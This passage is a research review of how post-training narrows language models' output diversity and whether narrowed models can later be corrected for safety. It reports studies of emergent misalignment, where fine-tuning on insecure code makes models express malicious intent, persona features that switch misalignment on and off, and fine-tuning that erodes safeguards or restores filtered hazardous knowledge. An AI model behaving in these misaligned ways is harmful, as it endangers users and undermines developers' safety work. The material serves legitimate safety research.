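Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model. They all descend from one base model, which had learned only to predict text, by three routes:

- **Think** reasons at length before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) rewards those of its own answers that pass a check.
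- **Instruct** goes through the same three stages but answers directly. Its SFT starts from the fine-tuned Think model and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** skips the first two stages and applies RL to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in their rewards and length of training.

The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, fiction and contested questions. They removed the reasoning text and compared the final answers in four ways:

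- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
- the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings
- how far the answers contradict one another, according to a separate language model
- the effective number of different answers, which uses the same representations of meaning and so is not an independent check

The table shows how each stage changed the diversity of meaning, in percentage points of the base model's level.

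| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its diversity during SFT. Instruct's SFT started from that narrowed model, so its broader examples raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This is consistent with the theory that outside samples can restore lost diversity. DPO then removed almost all of the gain.

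RL is the stage most like self-filtering, because the model learns from its own scored outputs. It had little effect on variety on average, although on the GSM8K word problems it reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's level. RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because it learned less. Its versions answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. A measurement based on sixteen samples would also miss the kind of loss that Chen and colleagues found at 256 attempts.

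These results don't show that repeated self-filtering narrowed Olmo 3. The most narrowing came from training on other models' answers. The data, the objective and the source of the answers all change from one stage to the next, and each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. DPO may have narrowed Think less than Instruct because Think was already narrower. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast between Think and Instruct to the breadth of the SFT data each was trained on, which is plausible, but the two also started SFT from different models.

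*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) also found the largest drop at SFT. Parikh used 96 prompts to ask models for one member of a category, such as a tree. The entropy of the answers fell from 3.19 to 1.09 bits over the training of OLMo 3.1 32B, and 88% of the drop came at SFT. The share was 73% for OLMo 3 7B. In Tülu 3 8B, SFT accounted for the whole drop, and entropy rose slightly afterwards.

Part of this drop comes from base models learning to answer questions at all. To reduce this effect, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the answers most popular among 105 other models. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share. SFT seems mostly to have made the models more likely to give answers they already favored.

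### Same meaning, different words

As in the museum example, training can make answers more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. On fiction prompts, Think's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. On GSM8K and algebra problems from MATH, however, its score for distinct word sequences also fell, from 0.45 to 0.32. Karouzos and colleagues' results are therefore more mixed than their description of the collapse as semantic and not lexical.

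They also report that easy tasks with one dominant strategy narrow most. After SFT, Think kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it was 92% accurate, and 54% on MATH geometry, where it was 50% accurate. Qin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their retraining loop. But ease doesn't explain the losses on every task. Think kept only 34% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although it answered just 10% correctly.

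### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss is usually welcome. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from narrowing among correct answers by measuring diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. Dividing the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers gives the share they call genuine narrowing.

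On GSM8K, for example, the diversity of all answers fell by 0.094 between the base model and the final Instruct model. Among correct answers it fell by 0.061, so about 65% of the loss was genuine narrowing. The next table shows the same calculation for the paper's published Instruct averages.

| Task | Drop among all answers | Drop among correct answers | Genuine narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format rules) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% |
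| MATH algebra | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% |

The paper's text gives somewhat different figures from its table for the share of the loss due to genuine narrowing, with 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. Only the MBPP figure differs greatly. It matches the share due to lost errors, so the researchers may have swapped the two shares. If the table is right, genuine narrowing accounts for most of the loss on five of the six tasks.

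The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The calculation requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and the base model's first answer was correct only 1.6% of the time. Its diversity among correct answers was therefore probably measured on a small set of unusually easy problems.

Even losing errors can affect a later filter that scores something else, as losing the warning did in the museum example.

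### Similarity within and between models

For open-ended prompts, researchers have mostly compared finished models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 such prompts. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

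Two answers can have a high similarity score without sharing an idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

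In their critique, Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers in two dimensions and described two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In Schaeffer and colleagues' new sample from 15 models, 80.5% of answers used a river, and the rest used many less common images. A filter that draws only a few answers could easily miss these rarer images.

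### Recovering variety without retraining

More random sampling makes outputs somewhat less alike. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 2 and switched to min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one. The share of similarity scores above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%. They conclude that developers should combine such methods with changes to training. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Verine and colleagues for the stronger claim that temperature cannot recover what training removed. Dang and colleagues, however, found that a higher temperature recovered some of the lost Pass@k.

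Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not recover diversity on any task, but their figures show exceptions. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, the final model's diversity of meaning doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse. A judge model chose them over human-written references 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. On most other tasks diversity barely changed, so the reasoning step was not causing the answers to be alike.

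Changing the prompt can elicit answers that the default prompt rarely produces. Schaeffer and colleagues report that doing so reliably increased the measured diversity of meaning, but Parikh's results suggest that this gain is limited. Asked to name a fruit, 44 models gave four different answers. Asked to name an unusual fruit, they gave 12, but durian made up 44% of the answers and the top three made up 84%. Examples that developers collect with such prompts may therefore still lack variety.

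### Successive releases from the same developer

If developers train each new model partly on the outputs of older ones, narrowing could build up from release to release. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers from different developers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues used, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

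These figures cannot show whether individual models narrowed, because Patel and colleagues took only one answer per prompt from each model. Two models' answers can become more alike because each model's answers vary less or because their typical answers move closer together.

Parikh sampled up to eight answers per prompt from successive releases by six developers. The main score measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of all the other models. By this score, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time. Claude models did too until some of the latest releases reversed the trend, and DeepSeek models moved in both directions. Across all six, the trend was no longer statistically significant once Parikh separated small models from large ones.

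The study also measures repetition by the share of distinct answers a model gives in eight attempts, which is 12.5% if all eight are the same. This rate fell from 33% for GPT-3.5 to 21% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 15%, and its answers were the most conventional of all 105 models. Claude Fable 5 gave less conventional answers, but its rate was only 20%. It named gouda in all eight attempts when asked for a cheese. A new release can therefore have different common answers without being much more varied.

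Later training can also make a model's answers more varied. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. Its successor, V3.2, which DeepSeek developed from it without a new pretraining run, did so in only seven. DeepSeek trained both versions partly on model-written reasoning, so such data does not always narrow a model's answers.

Differences between releases also depend on how companies serve their models. In 22 of the 25 models where Parikh could switch reasoning off, turning it on made answers more conventional. Of the 105 models, 47 ignored a temperature setting of zero. Companies rarely disclose how much of a new model's training data came from its predecessors, so trends across releases are weak evidence about the effects of self-training.

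### The closest measurements to safety

None of these studies measured refusals, warnings about danger or resistance to a user's false beliefs. The closest evidence comes from two of the Olmo 3 tasks.

On PRISM, a set of questions about contested topics, the diversity of meaning in Think's answers fell by 78%, and Instruct's fell by about the same amount. The researchers could not tell which viewpoints had disappeared. Some of the loss may again come from the removal of poor answers, since a judge model preferred Think's answers to the base model's 94% of the time. That share can't be calculated because the questions have no correct answers. Think's answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, which could reflect either a range of opinions or incoherence.

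TruthfulQA gives a more direct estimate of how often a later filter would have a correct answer to select. The table shows how often the first answer was correct and how often at least one of 16 was.

| Checkpoint | First answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 28.5% |
| Think after SFT | 9.7% | 21.5% |
| Think after DPO | 7.0% | 13.8% |
| Think after RL | 8.6% | 19.3% |
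| Instruct after RL | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Sampling 16 answers per question and keeping only the truthful ones would yield at least one example on 28.5% of the questions with the base model, but on only about 19% with either final model. Accuracy on the first answer fell by less than two percentage points, so tracking it would give little warning of this loss. Nobody trained these checkpoints on the truthful answers, so the figures show how many examples a correction would start with, not how well it would work.

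## Experiments on correcting a model after its behavior has been narrowed

A direct test would start with two copies of a model and put only one through several rounds of filtering for an ordinary trait such as clarity. Researchers would then apply the same safety filter to both copies, with the same number of samples, and compare the responses. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this. Existing studies measure capability instead of safety, narrow the model by some means other than self-filtering, or correct it with outside examples instead of a filter.

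Correcting a model by selecting among its own samples seems to work less well after its outputs have become less varied, though the evidence is thin and partly contradictory. Training a narrowed model on examples from outside sources often works quickly, unless the model lacks knowledge that the desired behavior requires.

### Selecting from the model's own samples

One experiment resembles the direct test with good and bad behavior swapped. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started with two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, one with the usual safety training and one trained without safety data. They used reinforcement learning to reward insecure code and wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. Models also became misaligned on unrelated prompts, where they expressed malicious intent or promoted illegal or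 unethical acts. This effect was substantially stronger in the version without safety training, as the theory predicts if safety training had made harmful outputs rare.

Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice gave a different result. Versions of GPT-4o with and without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model may matter more when training uses the model's own outputs. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the two methods were tested on different models, and safety training changes more than how often a model produces harmful outputs.

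The most useful comparison for capability comes from Gurung and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct programs and then applied reinforcement learning that also rewarded correct programs. They compared the ordinary version of the self-training round with two versions that made the model's attempts at each problem more varied. In one, the model listed several approaches to a problem. In the other, it drew up a decision tree of approaches and followed different paths through it. The researchers then gave each approach back to the model as a hidden instruction for writing a solution.

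The table shows pass@8, in percent, before and after reinforcement learning. The original model rarely solved the problems tested. The last column averages two problem sets from outside the training source.

| Starting model | Cobalt | Outside problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no self-training | 3.6 → 13.9 | 0.9 → 4.1 |
| Ordinary self-training | 4.9 → 17.3 | 1.1 → 4.0 |
| Varied, from a list | 14.3 → 19.4 | 7.6 → 7.2 |
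| Varied, from a tree | 14.1 → 20.9 | 6.7 → 8.1 |

The ordinary round of self-filtering did not weaken the model's response to the second round. The filtered model gained 12.4 points on Cobalt, compared with 10.3 for the original, and the two gained about the same on the outside sets. But the first round was small, since the ordinary samples solved only 42 of the 1,833 training problems. Both rounds also selected for correct programs, so the first had already trained the model toward the trait that the second rewarded. A safety filter that follows a clarity filter would not have this advantage.

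The varied models had the best final performance but improved the least during later training. A developer who cares only about final performance would prefer them, but their results are poor evidence that variety makes a model respond better to that training. They had already solved many of the easier problems, which left less room to improve. They had also trained on solutions to more problems. For example, the tree method solved 155 of the training problems, nearly four times as many as ordinary sampling.

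To separate variety from correctness, the researchers trained other models on only the incorrect varied solutions. On the outside sets, these models solved 12.8% (tree) and 14.8% (list) of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with about 8% for the best model trained on ordinary correct solutions. Variety therefore helped even without correct examples, but the researchers made this comparison before reinforcement learning.

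Results on other models and tasks were less consistent. With Nemotron 3 Nano, another four-billion-parameter model, every starting point led to a similar final level, but the varied ones reached it sooner. Gurung and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to plan the next passage of a story. After reinforcement learning, the tree version produced a useful plan within eight attempts for 18.8% of passages. The list version, which had also trained on varied data, did so for 5.5%, barely more than the ordinary version's 4.8%.

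*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) is closer in subject matter. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and compared three strengths of supervised fine-tuning before that stage. Light fine-tuning kept the outputs more diverse and led to the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Heavy fine-tuning did worse, as one would expect if it had removed useful variation. Fine-tuning so weak that the model had not properly learned its training examples did worst, so the model needed some competence as well as varied outputs.

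This is the closest evidence that variety helps a later safety correction, but the experiment changed the strength of fine-tuning, which affects quality as well as variety. The researchers also judged variety from the average and best scores of eight answers to harmless prompts. Those scores do not measure how much the model's behavior varied on harmful prompts.

### Bringing out safe behavior with a prompt

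*ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on their own safe answers. A frozen copy of the model answers harmful requests under an instruction that steers it toward refusal, a safety classifier removes unsafe answers, and the model trains on the rest. This made Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models substantially safer while largely preserving their reasoning ability. On the smallest Qwen3 model, the method also improved safety more than GRPO did. According to the paper, the method relies on safety knowledge left over from earlier training, which a base model may not have.

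*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives some evidence of how much this leftover behavior matters. The model answers ordinary prompts and learns from the token probabilities of a copy of itself that also sees a safety prompt. Before training, the researchers measured each safety prompt's flip rate, which reflects how often it turns unsafe behavior safe. The rates ranged from 9% to 78% across three models and three safety prompts. In all three models, training with safety prompts that had higher flip rates left the model less harmful.

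With only three prompts, a single model would produce a perfect ranking by chance one time in six, so the agreement across models is the stronger evidence. The result suggests that developers should measure what a narrowed model does when prompted as well as what it does by default.

*STAR-S* (2026) applies a safety filter over three rounds. In each round, the model gave one answer per prompt, and a classifier discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. The main experiments used the model from the second round. Because the safety filter was used from the first round, *STAR-S* tests repeated correction, not correction after another filter had narrowed the model. The two prompting studies also lack an unnarrowed copy of the model for comparison, and *ThinkSafe* leaves repeated rounds to future work.

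### Repairing a model with a few outside examples

Wang and colleagues also tested how easily outside examples could repair a misaligned model. They began with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned it on correct examples for 35 steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Good health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5%.

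After 180 steps of repair, some misaligned behaviors had not returned to their original levels on a broader set of tests. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Examples from another subject may therefore suppress the wider misbehavior without removing the fault that caused it.

Changes inside the model help explain why the repair was fast. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one associated with toxic characters. Bad fine-tuning made this feature more active. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. So a small amount of training could change many answers at once by making a few features more or less active.

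Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found the same kind of control in four open-weight models, as reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by adjusting single features in aligned models, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought rates down to near the original level. When they searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The features therefore seem to come from pretraining, and fine-tuning seems mostly to change how strongly they act.

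These results support the view that a lost safe behavior can be hidden and easy to restore, as in the maize lines that responded quickly to reversed selection. But they are not a direct test, because a single burst of bad examples caused the fault, while in a self-filtering loop the good behavior might disappear over many rounds. The examples used for the repair also came from outside the misaligned model, so the repair did not depend on how often that model still behaved well. The correct code was probably easy for the model to learn, because GPT-4o, the model it was derived from, had written such completions for the study. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to fix.

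### Why a narrow model can change faster

There is also a mathematical reason why outside examples might move a narrow model more quickly. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes the share of good outputs. In the simplest case, each answer is one token long and training on one prompt does not affect others. Let *g* be the share of good answers and *b* the share of bad ones. The change in *g* is then proportional to

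*g* × *b* × (drive + rebound).

The drive measures how much more the training examples resemble the model's good answers than its bad ones. The rebound is

*b* × (chance that two bad answers match) − *g* × (chance that two good answers match).

Suppose 90% of a model's answers are bad, all its good answers are identical, and developers train it on that good answer. The drive is 1. If all the bad answers are also identical, the rebound is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and the total is 1.8. If there are ten equally common bad answers, the rebound is 0.09 − 0.1, or −0.01, and the total is 0.99. The narrow model therefore improves about 1.8 times as fast at first. This is because a training step takes the most probability from the most likely answers, so one dominant bad answer loses probability faster than ten less common ones.

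The factor *g* × *b* reduces this advantage if narrowing has also made good answers rare. If only 0.1% of the narrow model's answers were good, it would improve about 45 times more slowly at first than the broad model, even though its bad answers were all identical. How strongly a self-filtered model responds to outside examples could depend on whether the speedup from having less varied bad answers is larger than the slowdown from having fewer good ones.

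The rebound also cannot restore a behavior by itself, so the training data must differ from what the model already produces. If a model trains on a faithful sample of its own outputs, the drive and rebound cancel exactly, consistent with the zero average gradient that Sumit and colleagues derived.

In experiments on safety training, Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the fine-tuning data and found changes consistent with a stronger rebound in narrower models. They also found that a model that had learned a good behavior, then lost much of it to later fine-tuning, relearned it faster than it had first learned it. This happened for safety, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of generated text. If earlier rounds of self-filtering had hidden a safe behavior in a similar way, retraining might bring it back quickly. The same mechanism can also undo safety, because a uniformly safe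 model should change quickly when trained on harmful examples.

The theory assumes small training steps and a stable pattern of influence between examples. It describes supervised fine-tuning on a given set of examples, so it does not cover the case where a filter finds no good samples.

### Drifting back toward pretrained behavior

A correction may work at first and then wear off. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, a property the paper calls elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Under this theory, further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Alignment datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, so the fit to alignment data worsens most.

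The researchers tested this by fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. One experiment used positive and negative film reviews, and another used safe and unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive examples started out better but declined faster and ended up performing worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

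In a separate experiment, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as evidence that returning to earlier behavior is easier. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so if the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text, training on it would give a lower loss even if the change in behavior were no easier.

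*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this idea from whole datasets to individual training examples. Huang and colleagues also observe that later fine-tuning reverses alignment, but they attribute the reversal to the model's current outputs rather than the size of its past datasets. In their account, a strongly misaligned model can rebound toward good behavior, just as an aligned model can rebound toward bad behavior.

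Elasticity could help or hurt the correction of a self-filtered model. If the loop had only covered up the variety learned in pretraining, a disturbance might restore some of it for a new filter to select from. But the pretrained behavior that returned would not necessarily be safe, and elasticity might also cause a small safety correction to fade later. Ji and colleagues measured sentiment and safety scores, so their experiments do not show whether variety returns.

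### Removing toxic text and removing hazardous knowledge

Two studies of pretraining data appear to support opposite conclusions about whether to remove harmful material. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that keeping some toxic text made toxicity easier to correct later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that removing text about dangerous biology made the model's knowledge of the subject harder to restore.

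Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried to correct the models by training them on outside examples with SFT or DPO, by prompting them to avoid toxic language, and by steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes. The table gives toxicity on the Toxigen test, from 0 to 100.

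| Correction | Clean text only | 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic text started more toxic than the clean model but ended less toxic after every correction. DPO lowered its toxicity score by 22 points, compared with less than 3 for the clean model. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10% toxic text. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's level.

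The clean model still scored 41.4 before correction, so a shortage of toxic outputs can't explain its weak response. The researchers suggest instead that a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so that reducing toxicity disturbs other abilities. In a small artificial model, a pattern overlapped less with others as it became more common in the training data. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately when the training data included 4chan. A narrowed model could therefore be harder to correct even when its outputs still vary in the relevant trait.

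The advantage is smaller after accounting for the side effects of steering. Strong steering damaged general language prediction more in the model trained with toxic text than in the clean one. At similar levels of damage, the model trained with toxic text was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second test (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers also attacked both strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with toxic text and 46% against the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

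In the biology experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% to 9% of the data. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, while a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened one such safeguard but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

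Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of change. Toxicity is a tendency, and a model can write an insult using words it has learned from ordinary text. Detailed biological knowledge consists of many separate facts that appear in only a small part of the training data, so learning a few of them does little to supply the rest. O'Brien and colleagues propose this distinction and support it with tests of another team's models, which had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. Those models were not consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data.

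The desired result also differs between the studies, because developers want detoxification to change the model but want attempts to restore dangerous knowledge to fail. In both experiments, the model with less exposure to the relevant material responded more weakly to later training. Corrective selection may also be less effective on a narrowed model, but neither experiment involved self-filtering. Removing documents before pretraining prevents a model from learning their contents, whereas filtering its outputs later may leave much of what it learned intact.

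Outside examples should therefore work quickly on a museum model that has stopped giving warnings but still knows the crossing is dangerous. If the model has lost that fact, developers would have to supply it again. They might not need to retrain the model, since the filtered biology models could answer questions about missing facts when the prompt included a passage containing them.
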